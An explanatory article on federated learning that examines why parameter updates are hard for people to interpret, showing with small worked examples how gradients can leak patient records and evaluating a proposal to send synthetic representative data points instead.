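# Why federated learning updates are hard for people to interpret, and what could be shared instead

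## What federated learning sends and who needs to read it

Federated learning lets many parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. These parties are called clients, and they may be millions of phones or a handful of hospitals. A coordinating server sends the current model to the clients, which train it on their own data and send back the resulting changes. The server then merges those changes into a new model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, with phones in mind. The best training data for a keyboard that predicts the next word is what people actually type, which includes private messages and passwords. Google now trains models for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, also describe working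 systems at Apple and Meta.

Federated learning leaves the raw data where they are, so most of what a person could have looked at is not shared. The people who run, join or check a federated system see either long lists of numbers or nothing.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual scheme. In each round, the server picks some clients, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on free wi-fi. These clients download the current global model and a training program, which each client runs on its own data. The server then combines the results and uses them to update the global model. A typical phone application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

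For this purpose a model is a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, a client works out how fast the error on its data would grow if each parameter went up slightly. The list of those slopes is the gradient. The client then moves every parameter a small way against its slope:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta g$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the method that became standard, each client usually repeats this step many times before it reports back. The server then averages the clients' parameters and gives more weight to clients with more data:

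$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $w_{t+1}^k$ is client $k$'s model weights after local training in round $t$, $n_k is the number of examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in that round.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 2.0, and a learning rate of 0.1. Client A has 100 examples and computes a gradient of −4, so one step moves the parameter to 2.4. Client B has 300 examples and computes a gradient of +4, so its step moves the parameter to 1.6. The server weights each result by the client's share of the examples, and the new global value is 0.25 × 2.4 + 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.8. The server could also use only the changes, which are called parameter updates. The weighted average of +0.4 from A and −0.4 from B is −0.2, and 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Since the server knows the starting value, the update and the trained parameter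 carry the same information.

After a single local step, the update is the gradient times a known constant, so the server can recover the gradient by division. After many steps, the update is the total of many gradients, each taken at a slightly different point, and the server receives only the total. In one of McMahan and colleagues' settings, a client took about 1,200 steps between reports. The update also has one entry for every parameter, and the models in their experiments ranged from 199,210 parameters to nearly five million.

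Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks can produce a bad model. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition networks trained from different random starting points. When both networks started from the same point, the average did better than either. This is why every client in a round starts from the same global model. An update therefore makes sense only as a change to that model.

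### Clients whose data differ

The two clients in the example pulled in opposite directions, as often happens in practice. Statisticians call data IID (independent and identically distributed) when each client's examples look like a random draw from everybody's. Federated data are usually non-IID. Avent and colleagues describe several ways clients can differ. The mix of labels may vary, as when only Australian phones hold many photos of kangaroos. Things with the same label may look different, such as parked cars, which have snow on them in some regions and never in others. People may also give the same thing different labels, and some clients have far more data than others.

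To test an extreme case, McMahan and colleagues sorted a standard set of handwritten digits by label, cut it into 200 pieces and gave each of 100 clients two pieces, so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. With the 1,200-step setting, FedAvg needed 173 rounds to reach 99% accuracy, compared with 18 when they shuffled the data first. In another setting it took 1,000 rounds, about twice as many as a simpler method that sends one gradient per round. They took it as a sign of robustness that averaging helped at all with data split this way, which seems fair. But *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) still lists differences between clients as a challenge for FedAvg.

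These differences also matter to anyone trying to learn from an individual update. A client that holds only sevens and nines will send an update quite unlike those of other clients, even though nothing is wrong with its data. A client with a broken camera or mislabelled records may also send an unusual update. Someone has to know something about the clients' data to tell the two cases apart.

### Keeping single contributions out of sight

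An update can reveal more than its sender intends. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a common design for next-word models in which each vocabulary word has at least one parameter of its own. Its gradient is non-zero only if the user typed that word, so the non-zero entries show which words the user recently typed.

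The server doesn't need that list, because it can compute a weighted average from sums alone. In the example above, A could send its change multiplied by its number of examples (0.4 × 100 = 40), and B could do the same (−0.4 × 300 = −120). The server could then divide the total, −80, by the 400 examples to get −0.2 without seeing the 40 or the −120.

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but hides the individual updates. Suppose one client holds 3 and another holds 5. They secretly agree on a random mask, say 7. The first client adds the mask and sends 10, while the second subtracts it and sends −2. The server adds 10 and −2 and learns only the sum, 8.

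In the real protocol, every pair of clients shares a mask for every entry of the update, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so a masked number looks random to the server. Some phones drop out midway, which would leave uncancelled masks in the total. The clients therefore exchange encrypted fragments of their secrets beforehand, so that those that remain can help the server remove the leftover masks. For about a thousand users and a million entries, Bonawitz and colleagues report that each user transfers 1.73 times as much data as the plain update contains. Later versions reduce the server's work. *DisAgg* (2026) describes one that pairs each client with only a limited set of neighbours.

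The sum can still reveal something. If "chemotherapy" appears in it, somebody in the group typed that word. Differential privacy limits this leak. It guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^\varepsilon$, apart from a tiny allowance $\delta$ for failure. Engineers usually achieve this by capping the size of each client's update and adding random noise to the total. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger protection and generally more noise.

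Daly and colleagues report more than thirty deployed Gboard language models with $\varepsilon$ between 0.994 and 13.69. One person's data can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at the low end of that range, and close to 900,000 times as likely at the high end. The latter is a weak worst-case guarantee, although the leakage in practice may be far smaller. These figures assume that the server adds the noise as specified.

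### What else a client could send

A parameter update is only one of the things that a client can compute from its data. Vargas Guerrero, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Weights and Gradients*, offer a definition of a federated message that is wide enough for the rest:

$$M_k = F_k(D_k, \theta)$$

$D_k$ is the data client $k$ holds, $\theta$ is whatever the server has shared beforehand, and $F_k$ is the computation the client runs. In FedAvg, $\theta$ is the global model and $F_k$ is local training. If the server asks hospitals for the average age of their patients, $\theta$ is the question and each hospital's message is one number. The message must depend on the data but must not be the raw dataset. This is a weak requirement, since a client could meet it by sending all its records but one. The paper treats privacy as a separate property: a message is private only if noise, encryption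 or averaging limits what it leaks about individual records.

Vargas Guerrero and colleagues sort messages into three families:

- Model structures cover the weights and updates of neural networks, and also the coefficients of a linear model, the statistics behind a decision tree's splits and the centres of clusters.
- Statistical summaries are counts, means, histograms and the like.
- Data-conditioned representations are objects that a client computes from particular samples or builds to resemble them. They include embeddings (the internal numbers that a network produces for a record), synthetic records, and the predictions of a client's model on a shared set of examples.

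A message's family does not determine whether a person can read it. An analyst can tell from a linear model's coefficients which features push a prediction up or down, but can't tell this from a deep network's weights. Anyone can look at a synthetic photograph, but an embedding is a row of numbers. Some systems also mix the families. In *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026), clients reduce their images to a few kilobytes of statistics per class and send those through secure aggregation. The server adds noise for differential privacy and generates synthetic images from the result, so the operator has pictures to look at even though the clients sent only statistics.

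Vargas Guerrero and colleagues classified 202 publications to see which families researchers use. Model structures remain the largest group, but the other two have grown markedly since about 2021. They call the review work in progress, and their search makes the growth hard to interpret. They looked for phrases such as "Federated Analytics" and "Synthetic Data Federated Learning" and left out papers that take the parameter update for granted, so the search was bound to find plenty of alternatives. The lead of model structures is therefore a safer finding than the growth of the other two, and it is probably larger across the whole field. A count of papers is also weak evidence of which messages deployed systems send.

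### Who needs to read the messages

The server's operator wants to find faults. Avent and colleagues note that experienced engineers often look at samples of their training data to check for serious errors, understand why a model misclassifies something, or find outliers and bias. They cannot do this in federated learning, and Avent and colleagues call finding privacy-preserving substitutes a major open problem. An early proposal by Augenstein and colleagues was to train a generator under differential privacy and inspect the synthetic examples it produces. Secure aggregation makes faults even harder to find because it masks each client's update. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a malicious client can submit any parameters behind this mask, and a server without its own test data will struggle to notice.

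The participant worries instead about what leaves the device. Avent and colleagues write that, ideally, everyone who takes part could reason easily and accurately about what their participation might reveal, and decide on that basis whether to join. Users of the early systems could at best decline to take part or, with the right skills, inspect the program on the phone and its network traffic. For the years from 2025, Daly and colleagues set the higher goal of providing a human-readable summary of the purpose and privacy properties of every computation that used a person's data. Such a summary describes the computation, but the message sent from the device could stay as opaque as before. A readable message would also let participants compare what was sent with their own data, which they know.

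An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an independent expert acting for users, needs evidence that the system does what its operator claims. Daly and colleagues concede that current systems offer little means of verifying what the server computes, and that even the clients' work can be hard to verify. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verification methods for federated learning among organisations, counts a system as verifiable if selected parties can check that all participants carried out their tasks correctly and without deviation. Reading what clients send is not enough to meet that standard. The survey excludes methods that only search for unusual values, because a rare value may be valid and the search cannot show whether a client did its computation correctly. Similarly, an auditor cannot tell from a convincing synthetic image alone whether the client made it from real records.

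These needs conflict. The operator wants to examine each client's contribution, but the participant may want to keep it from the operator in particular. A message that satisfies one of them can easily fail the other, or leave the auditor with nothing to check.

Researchers have proposed three approaches. The first replaces updates with messages that people can read. In *Interpretable Data Fusion for Distributed Learning*, Fan, Geng and colleagues (2024) object that federated learning offers no human interpretability, and propose that clients send synthetic data points that each represent many real ones. *Representative Learning for Distributed Support Vector Machines* (2026) applies the same idea to an older type of classifier. Other proposals of this kind use condensed images, rules, predictions or text. The second approach keeps the updates and computes explanations from them. Researchers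 who take the third approach think nobody should read any single client's contribution, and look for ways to check the system without doing so. The three groups disagree most over whether readable messages expose more private data, and whether reading them helps anyone catch and correct a fault.

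## Why a parameter update means little to a human reader

Fan and colleagues, who argue for sharing synthetic data points, write that the updates clients send now "lack intuitive physical meaning" and that human operators cannot comprehend them. Their only support is that people can easily interpret an image but not the parameter updates of a deep network, and they don't explain the difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Towards Interpretable Federated Learning*, attribute the difficulty to models with millions of parameters and strongly non-linear behaviour. But much of the difficulty already appears in a model with three parameters, which is small enough to check by hand.

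### One patient, three numbers

Suppose some clinics want to predict whether a patient will come back within a month. Their model uses the patient's number of earlier visits, $x_1$, and number of medicines, $x_2$. It multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)}}$$

This model is called a logistic unit. The label $y$ is 1 if the patient came back and 0 if not. With the usual error measure for such models, cross-entropy, the gradient from one patient is:

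$$\text{weight gradient} = (p-y)\,(x_1,x_2) \qquad \text{bias gradient} = p-y$$

Both weights and the bias start at zero, so the model gives every patient a probability of 0.5. One clinic has a single patient, Ada, who had two earlier visits, takes one medicine and came back. Her record is (2, 1) with label 1, so $p-y$ is −0.5. The weight gradient is therefore (−1, −0.5) and the bias gradient is −0.5.

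Few people would recognize a patient's record in those three numbers, but dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives Ada's record, (2, 1). The sign of the bias gradient also reveals her label, since $p-y$ is negative only if $y$ is 1. The server doesn't need to know the learning rate, which multiplies both parts of the update and so cancels in the division.

The same division works in much larger models. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* (Phong, Aono and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that gradients can leak local data to a server whose operator follows the rules but is curious. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version for fully connected layers, in which every unit has its own weight for every input. Anyone with the gradient from one example can compute the input to any such layer in the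 network, unless the relevant slopes are all zero. If all the earlier layers are also fully connected, they can work back to the original input.

This shortcut doesn't work for other layers. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) attributes the exact solution to the lack of weight sharing in a fully connected layer. A convolutional layer, the standard component of image models, applies the same few weights at every position in the image. Its gradient adds up the contributions from all those positions, so it mixes parts of the image together even when the client trains on only one image.

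### Two patients in one gradient

Now the clinic gets a second patient, Ben, who had no earlier visits, takes three medicines and did not come back. His record is (0, 3) with label 0. At the same starting model, his weight gradient is (0, 1.5) and his bias gradient is 0.5. Averaging his gradients with Ada's gives a weight gradient of (−0.5, 0.5) and a bias gradient of 0, so the division no longer works because the divisor is zero.

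Other patients could have produced exactly the same numbers. A clinic with a returning patient at (5, 0) and a non-returning patient at (3, 2) would send the same gradient. So would any clinic with one patient of each kind if the non-returning patient had two fewer visits and two more medicines than the returning patient. A reader who knows that the clinic has one patient of each kind can work out this difference, but not either patient's record.

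Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, describe what the division gives in general. If $e_i$ is the value of $p-y$ for example $i$, the result for a logistic unit is:

$$\frac{\sum_i e_i\,x^{(i)}}{\sum_i e_i}$$

This is an affine combination of the inputs, which means a weighted combination whose weights add up to 1. Unlike the weights in an ordinary average, these can be negative or greater than 1, so the result can lie well outside the range of the real data. The combination is undefined when the errors cancel, as Ada's and Ben's did.

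### The same patients at different models

The gradient also depends on the model the server sent out. The table shows the gradient the clinic would compute from Ada and Ben at three starting points, with the bias at zero each time.

| Starting weights | Mean weight gradient | Mean bias gradient | Result of the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | undefined |
| (1, 0) | (−0.119, 0.690) | 0.190 | (−0.63, 3.63) |
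| (3, −3) | (−0.047, −0.024) | −0.024 | (2.01, 0.99) |

With weights (1, 0), the model gives Ada a probability of 0.88 and Ben 0.5. The division then produces a patient record with −0.63 earlier visits. This impossible value arises because, according to Bouros and Liavas's formula, the record is −0.31 times Ada's plus 1.31 times Ben's.

With weights (3, −3), the model predicts with near certainty that Ben will stay away, so he produces almost no error and contributes almost nothing to the gradient. Ada still contributes a little because her probability is 0.95 and not 1, so the division almost recovers her record. The clinic has the same two patients as before, but this time the update reveals much more about Ada than about Ben.

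The gradient for the medicines weight also changes sign. In the first two rows it is positive, so training lowers the weight, which fits the data because the patient with more medicines stayed away. In the last row it is negative, so training raises the weight, because a weight of −3 makes the predicted chance of Ada attending slightly too low. Someone who read the update as a description of the clinic's patients would draw opposite conclusions from the same records. To interpret it, they would need to know the model's errors on data they cannot see.

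Geiping and colleagues separate a gradient's size from its direction. They argue that the size reflects only how well the current model already fits the example, while the direction can carry a lot of information about the example. The size can still help people find errors in the data. If the clinic had wrongly recorded Ada's label as 0, her gradient at weights (3, −3) would be about 20 times as large. Li and colleagues describe methods that rely on the tendency of clients with noisy data to send unusually large updates. But Ada's gradient would be just as large if she really had stayed away, so its size alone can't show that the record is wrong.

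### Hidden units have no fixed names

Each weight in the clinic's model at least belongs to a named input, but most weights in a deep network connect hidden units. These units take in the results of other units and pass on their own, and nobody assigns them a meaning in advance.

A weight's effect depends on the weights around it. A ReLU, a common type of hidden unit, passes on positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero. If a network has a single ReLU with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, an input of 1 produces an output of 6. A second network with an incoming weight of 6 and an outgoing weight of 1 gives the same output as the first for every input, but its gradients differ. At an input of 1, the first network's output rises by 3 for each unit added to the incoming weight and by 2 for each unit added to the outgoing weight. In the second network, it rises by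 1 for the incoming weight and 6 for the outgoing weight. A client with the same data would therefore send different updates for the two networks, even though they behave identically.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many parameter changes that don't affect a network's behaviour. Some of them apply to the attention layers of transformers, the architecture behind current language models. An attention head computes two sets of numbers from the text, called queries and keys, and compares them. A compensating change to the key weights can cancel any invertible linear transformation of the query weights, so the comparison gives the same result.

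The simplest change is to reorder the hidden units and move each unit's weights along with it. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the minimum number of orderings for a plain network with hidden layers of $n_1, \dots, n_L$ units:

$$n_1! \times n_2! \times \dots \times n_L!$$

The smaller of the digit-recognition networks that McMahan and colleagues trained has two hidden layers of 200 units. The units in each layer can be reordered, along with their weights, in more than $10^{749}$ ways without changing the network's output, so weight number 5,000 has no meaning that holds across networks. An engineer who finds that unit 17 responds to wheels in one model learns nothing about unit 17 in a model someone else trained from scratch.

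The server can still compare clients' updates entry by entry within a round, because all clients start from the same global model and unit 17 is the same unit for everybody. Suppose Ada and Ben belonged to different clinics and the starting weights were zero. Including the bias, Ada's gradient is (−1, −0.5, −0.5) and Ben's is (0, 1.5, 0.5). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives −1. Because the result is negative, a small training step that improves the prediction for one patient worsens it for the other. The server can detect this disagreement between the clinics without knowing what any weight means, but it doesn't learn what they disagree about.

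### Features that span many units

Readers can sometimes get around the naming problem by working out what each unit in the current model does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected language networks by hand and found single units that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many units respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and people's names, depending on context.

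The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Suppose two units have to represent three features. The network can give each feature its own pattern of activity across both units:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for feature 2, a later layer multiplies the two activities by −0.5 and 0.87 and adds the results. The sum is about 1 if only feature 2 is present and about −0.5 if only one of the others is. If two features are present, the check for each gives only 0.5. The scheme therefore works best when few features occur at once.

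The first unit responds to all three features here, so changing its incoming weights affects all three. An update that improves the model's handling of one feature must also change weights used for the others, and the update's entries don't show which feature it was for.

Researchers still treat superposition as a hypothesis about real networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, find unanswered theoretical and empirical questions about how it works in trained models. A unit with several meanings doesn't prove superposition, because a network with enough room for every feature could still represent them in directions that don't line up with single units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that units with one meaning and units with several can occur in the same layer, and suggests that the network may reserve units for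 important or frequent features and make the rest share. If so, some faults would be harder for an operator to find, because something that only a few clients have, such as a broken camera, is the kind of feature that would end up in shared units.

Even these findings mostly concern the activity of units, while clients send changes to parameters. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, say that researchers have made little progress in understanding how parameters carry out a network's computations. A network's parameters form one long list with no obvious division into parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, notes that reading raw parameters one at a time assumes that mechanisms line up with single weights. A mechanism may instead span several layers.

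Bushnaq and colleagues try to find better parts by splitting the weights into many simple components, trained so that only a few are needed for any given input and removing the others does little harm. They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and four layers. Many of the components were easy to interpret, and those in the attention layers typically spanned several heads. They were also able to edit the model by hand to change how it predicts emotions in text.

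This is evidence that people can understand parameters with enough work. But the model was small by current standards, and the researchers studied it after training, while the operator of a federated server would want to interpret a change to a model that is still being trained. The researchers also worked out what its components do partly by looking at the text that activated them. A server operator can't see the clients' text and would have to use public or synthetic examples, which may lack whatever is unusual about a client.

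### Local steps, compression and noise

So far each update has come from a single gradient. When a FedAvg client takes several steps, the total update also depends on the order of the records, which the server normally doesn't know. Suppose the clinic starts with both weights and the bias at zero, uses a learning rate of 1 and trains on one patient at a time. If it trains on Ada and then Ben, the weights and bias change by (1.00, −2.14, −0.38). If it trains on Ben first, they change by (1.76, −0.62, 0.38). The patients are the same in both cases, but even the sign of the bias change is different.

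Clients may also compress an update to save bandwidth, either by sending only the largest entries or by rounding heavily, in the extreme case to signs alone. The gradient at weights (1, 0), with the bias included, is (−0.119, 0.690, 0.190). Keeping only the largest entry gives (0, 0.690, 0), and keeping only the signs gives (−1, 1, 1). Either version can still help to train the model, but dividing its entries no longer gives the combination of inputs in the table.

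Noise can similarly mislead someone reading a single update. Suppose the client adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each entry. The smallest entry, −0.119, then has about a 41% chance of arriving with the wrong sign, compared with 8% for the largest. If 100 clients sent the same gradient with independent noise and the server averaged them, the smallest entry would have less than a 1% chance of having the wrong sign. A server can therefore train on many noisy updates even though any one of them would often mislead a reader.

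### Unreadable, uninformative and withheld

People who call updates opaque may mean that nobody can read them, that they contain little information about the data, or that someone hides them. Any of these can be true without the others.

Ada's update was unreadable but held her complete record. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, and they expect it to contain much less. Ada's update contained just as much. Their expectation is more reasonable for large batches, where many different datasets can produce the same gradient, and for compressed or noisy updates, which lose some of the information.

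How hard an update is for a person to interpret is a poor guide to how hard it is for a program. Vargas Guerrero and colleagues count it as an advantage that model updates encode data in a form that is hard to interpret directly. Later in the same paper, they say that early federated systems relied on this complexity as a natural shield, and that researchers have repeatedly shown it to be vulnerable. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026) report in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* that an attacker who only observes single-step gradients can recover 94–100% of image batches of up to 128.

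Larger layers can make an update harder for a person to read but more informative to a program. With two patients and one unit, the division gives a single point on the straight line through both records. A second unit that is active for both patients will usually give another point, which is enough to determine the line. For larger batches, the line becomes a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and Bouros and Liavas show how to estimate it when there are at least as many usable units as examples. Without noise, an observer can typically work out the number of examples too, but finding the individual records takes further work.

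Withholding concerns who can see an update. If Ada and Ben belonged to different clinics that used secure aggregation, the server would receive only the sum of their gradients, (−1, 1, 0), which is also what a single clinic with both patients would have produced. That sum is as hard to read as any other update, and it still reveals the difference between the two patients. Access can also be temporary. McMahan and colleagues see no reason to store updates once the server has applied them, so an auditor a month later may have nothing to examine.

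Fan and colleagues are right that parameter updates are hard to read, but their own remedy relies on updates being informative, because each client builds its synthetic point to reproduce a gradient. A more readable format can help an operator who already has the messages, but not one who isn't allowed to see them, and it cannot restore details that averaging or noise has removed.

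## Sending one synthetic data point per batch

Fan and colleagues want the server to receive something that looks like a patient, unlike the three small numbers Ada's clinic sent. In their scheme, a client takes a batch of its records and computes one artificial record, called a representative. Training on the representative should change the model in nearly the same way as training on the whole batch. The client sends the representative to the server, which trains on it.

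The best argument for sending a synthetic point is that it has the same format as the data. One made from patient records has a number of visits and a number of medicines, and one made from photographs is a picture. A nurse could judge whether a synthetic patient record looks plausible without knowing anything about the model. If a clinic's software had multiplied every visit count by ten, she might see a typical patient with 30 visits and know that something was wrong. The server trains on the same record she sees, so she doesn't have to trust a separate explanation, although what she notices may not be what changes the model. Fan and colleagues add that an observer has one point to look at per batch instead of dozens, which should make outliers easier to spot and training easier to follow.

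### How a client builds a representative

At the start of a round the server sends out the global model, as in FedAvg. Each participating client then does the following:

1. It draws a batch of $B$ records that all have the same label.
2. It averages the records to get $\bar x$, and averages their gradients to get $\bar g$.
3. It searches for a small change $\delta$ to the average record that brings the record's own gradient as close as possible to $\bar g$.
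4. It sends the changed record, $x^r = \bar x + \delta^*$, with the label and the batch size.
5. It stores the mismatch that remains, called the residual, and corrects for it in the next round.

The search in step 3 solves this problem:

$$\delta^* = \underset{\|\delta\|_2 \le s}{\arg\min}\ \left\| g(\bar x + \delta) - \bar g + \tau \right\|_2$$

Here $g(\cdot)$ is the gradient that the current model gives for a single record with the batch's label, $\tau$ is the residual from the previous round (zero at first), and $s$ is the largest change allowed. The server then computes the representative's gradient for itself and steps as if it had received $B$ copies of the record:

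$$w \leftarrow w - \eta B\, g(x^r)$$

All records in the batch must have the same label because a single record can move the bias in only one direction. With the weights and bias at zero, Ada and Ben's mean bias gradient was 0, but a single patient's would be either −0.5 or 0.5.

The bound $s$ keeps the representative close to the average record. If $s$ is zero, the client sends the plain average. A larger $s$ allows a better match, but the representative may look less like the data. Fan and colleagues don't report the value of $s$ they used.

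By the end of step 2, the client already has the exact gradient and could send it. The search takes extra computation, but it produces a message that people can look at and that is often much smaller. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, while even the smaller of McMahan and colleagues' digit networks has over 250 times as many parameters. The server still has to send out the whole model every round, though, and Fan and colleagues deferred a proper analysis of communication overhead.

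### Two patients and one representative

Suppose Ada's clinic has another returning patient, Cora, with four earlier visits and one medicine. The two records are (2, 1) and (4, 1), both with label 1, and their average is (3, 1).

With the weights and bias at zero, the model makes the same error of −0.5 on every returning patient. The mean weight gradient is therefore −0.5 times the average record, or (−1.5, −0.5), and the mean bias gradient is −0.5. A single returning patient with the average record, (3, 1), produces the same gradients, so the plain average represents the batch exactly.

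With weights (1, 0) and the bias still at zero, the model makes a larger error on Ada (−0.119) than on Cora (−0.018), so Ada counts for more in the gradient. The table compares the client's target gradient with the gradients that two single points can each produce.

| Source of the gradient | Visits weight | Medicines weight | Bias | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada and Cora (target) | −0.155 | −0.069 | −0.069 | – |
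| Average record, (3, 1) | −0.142 | −0.047 | −0.047 | 0.033 |
| Closest single point, (2.79, 1.19) | −0.161 | −0.069 | −0.058 | 0.012 |

No single point gives all three target numbers. A point's bias gradient equals the model's error on it, so the error would have to be −0.069. Dividing the target weight gradient by that error gives the record (2.26, 1). But the model's error on a patient with 2.26 visits is −0.094, and the error is −0.069 only at 2.61 visits.

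The closest point is still quite readable as a returning patient with nearly three earlier visits and about one medicine. The medicines value of 1.19 is slightly odd, since both real patients take exactly one medicine. The extra 0.19 comes entirely from the search, which raises the medicines value to make up for the smaller error at 2.79 visits.

The residual is the representative's gradient minus the target, here (−0.006, 0, 0.011). In the next round the client subtracts it from the new target, which adds back whatever the representative's gradient missed. This correction can help only because the model and the batch change between rounds. If neither changed, the search would return the same point again, because no small move of the point can reduce the remaining error. Fan and colleagues found that CNN training gave notably better results with the residual than without it.

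### The method's origin in statistics

The idea began as a way to save computing time. In *Score-Matching Representative Approach for Big Data Analysis with Generalized Linear Models*, Li and Yang (2018) wanted to fit models to very large datasets, such as the records of 170 million US flights. A generalized linear model, such as the clinic's logistic unit, computes a weighted total of its inputs and passes it through a fixed function. Statisticians call the gradient with its sign reversed the "score".

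Their method divides the data into blocks and replaces each block with one point, weighted by the number of records in the block. It first uses each block's average as its point and fits the model to these points. It then rebuilds each point so that its score matches the block's score at the fitted parameters, and fits the model again. Li and Yang found that three rebuilds are usually enough. In the journal version, Li and Yang (2022) recommend the method especially for data that must stay where they are or travel over a slow network, conditions close to those of federated learning.

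The statistical version can match Ada and Cora exactly because it allows a representative that could not be a real record. A bias is the same as a weight on an extra input that equals 1 in every real record, and Li and Yang let that input vary. The exact representative at weights (1, 0) is then (2.86, 1.26), with the extra input also at 1.26. If the extra input must be 1, the only exact match is (2.26, 1) with a label of 0.97 instead of 1. Fan and colleagues fix both the extra input and the label, which keeps the representative closer to a real record but leaves a residual.

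Li and Yang also prove a limit on the error:

$$\|\tilde w - \hat w\| = O(\sqrt{\Delta})$$

Here $\hat w$ is the result of fitting all the data, $\tilde w$ is the result of fitting the representatives, and $\Delta$ is the largest distance between two records in the same block. For small blocks, the error is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\Delta}$, so halving this bound requires blocks a quarter as wide. The error is zero if all records within each block have identical inputs.

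In one of Li and Yang's simulations, with a million records, seven inputs and 1,000 blocks, the typical error in the coefficients was 0.0037 with the full data, 0.0041 with score matching and 0.0179 with plain block averages. When the inputs had very different spreads, estimates from block averages missed the true values of 0.5 by about 0.21, while estimates from score matching missed by 0.0039. Score matching did worse on a model for counts, with an error of 0.0122 compared with 0.0002 for the full data. A representative occasionally fell outside the range of its block, and Li and Yang suggest replacing such a point with the block's average.

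These guarantees don't carry over to neural networks. The proof assumes an error function with a single lowest point, but a deep network's error function has a much more complicated shape. Fan and colleagues extend the method to deep networks without proving a new bound. Their blocks are probably also wide, since two handwritten zeros can differ in many pixels.

### Tests against FedAvg

Fan and colleagues tested their method on two datasets. Image Segmentation is a small dataset in which each record is a row of numerical measurements taken from images. MNIST contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They describe giving each client 200 images with a single label, and they ran the comparison with two or four clients. They used two networks, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with fully connected layers and a convolutional network (CNN) with two convolutional layers and one linear layer.

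| Data | Network | Clients | FedAvg accuracy | Accuracy with representatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Segmentation | MLP | 2 | 92.38% | 91.43% |
| MNIST | MLP | 2 | 90.75% | 90.93% |
| MNIST | MLP | 4 | 90.28% | 89.94% |
| MNIST | CNN | 2 | 98.18% | 98.32% |
| MNIST | CNN | 4 | 95.97% | 97.59% |

Representatives have a clear lead only in the last row. The other gaps are below one percentage point, with representatives ahead in some rows and behind in others. Fan and colleagues report no repeated runs, so a different random start might reverse these small gaps. They conclude that the advantage of representatives grows with model complexity and the number of clients. The CNN results fit this, but with the MLP, representatives were slightly ahead with two clients and slightly behind with four.

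Fan and colleagues also don't say whether the MNIST test covered only the clients' digits or whether there were many more clients than the two or four that took part at a time. One of these must be true, because if there were only two clients with one digit each, the network would never see the other eight digits and couldn't get much more than 20% of a ten-digit test right. MNIST has enough images for 300 clients with 200 each. Testing only the clients' digits would be a much easier task than learning all ten from many clients.

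FedAvg may also be the wrong baseline. A representative is meant to imitate the batch gradient, so the obvious comparison is with clients that send the gradient itself. That method also updates the global model after every batch, and it beat one version of FedAvg in McMahan and colleagues' test with unevenly split digits. Some of the lead in the last row may therefore come from frequent updates. The step size matters too. With a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 64, the server changes the model by 0.064 times the representative's gradient. A baseline that applied the same learning rate to a mean gradient would take steps 64 times smaller, and it is unclear whether the FedAvg clients did this.

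The centralised tests come closer to isolating the effect of replacing a batch with one point. Fan and colleagues trained on all the data in one place, once conventionally and once with representatives. Accuracy on the segmentation data was 94.29% both ways. On MNIST it fell from 93.97% to 91.72% with the MLP and from 98.87% to 98.74% with the CNN. This is decent evidence that small networks can learn easy tasks from one synthetic point per batch, but weak evidence about large models or harder images. The federated tests also used only two or four clients, while a typical deployment has thousands of phones.

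### From points to clouds

Later work in this line, which its developers call representative learning, has mostly used simpler models. *Representative Learning for Distributed Support Vector Machines* reviews how it developed. In 2024 Zheng, Li and Yang refined the method by also using the outcomes to form blocks. A 2026 paper by Li averages the outcomes on a transformed scale, which suits non-linear models better. Another variant fixes the extra input from the bias example. Keren Li, who also worked with Fan, is an author of every paper named here, so the method has had little independent testing.

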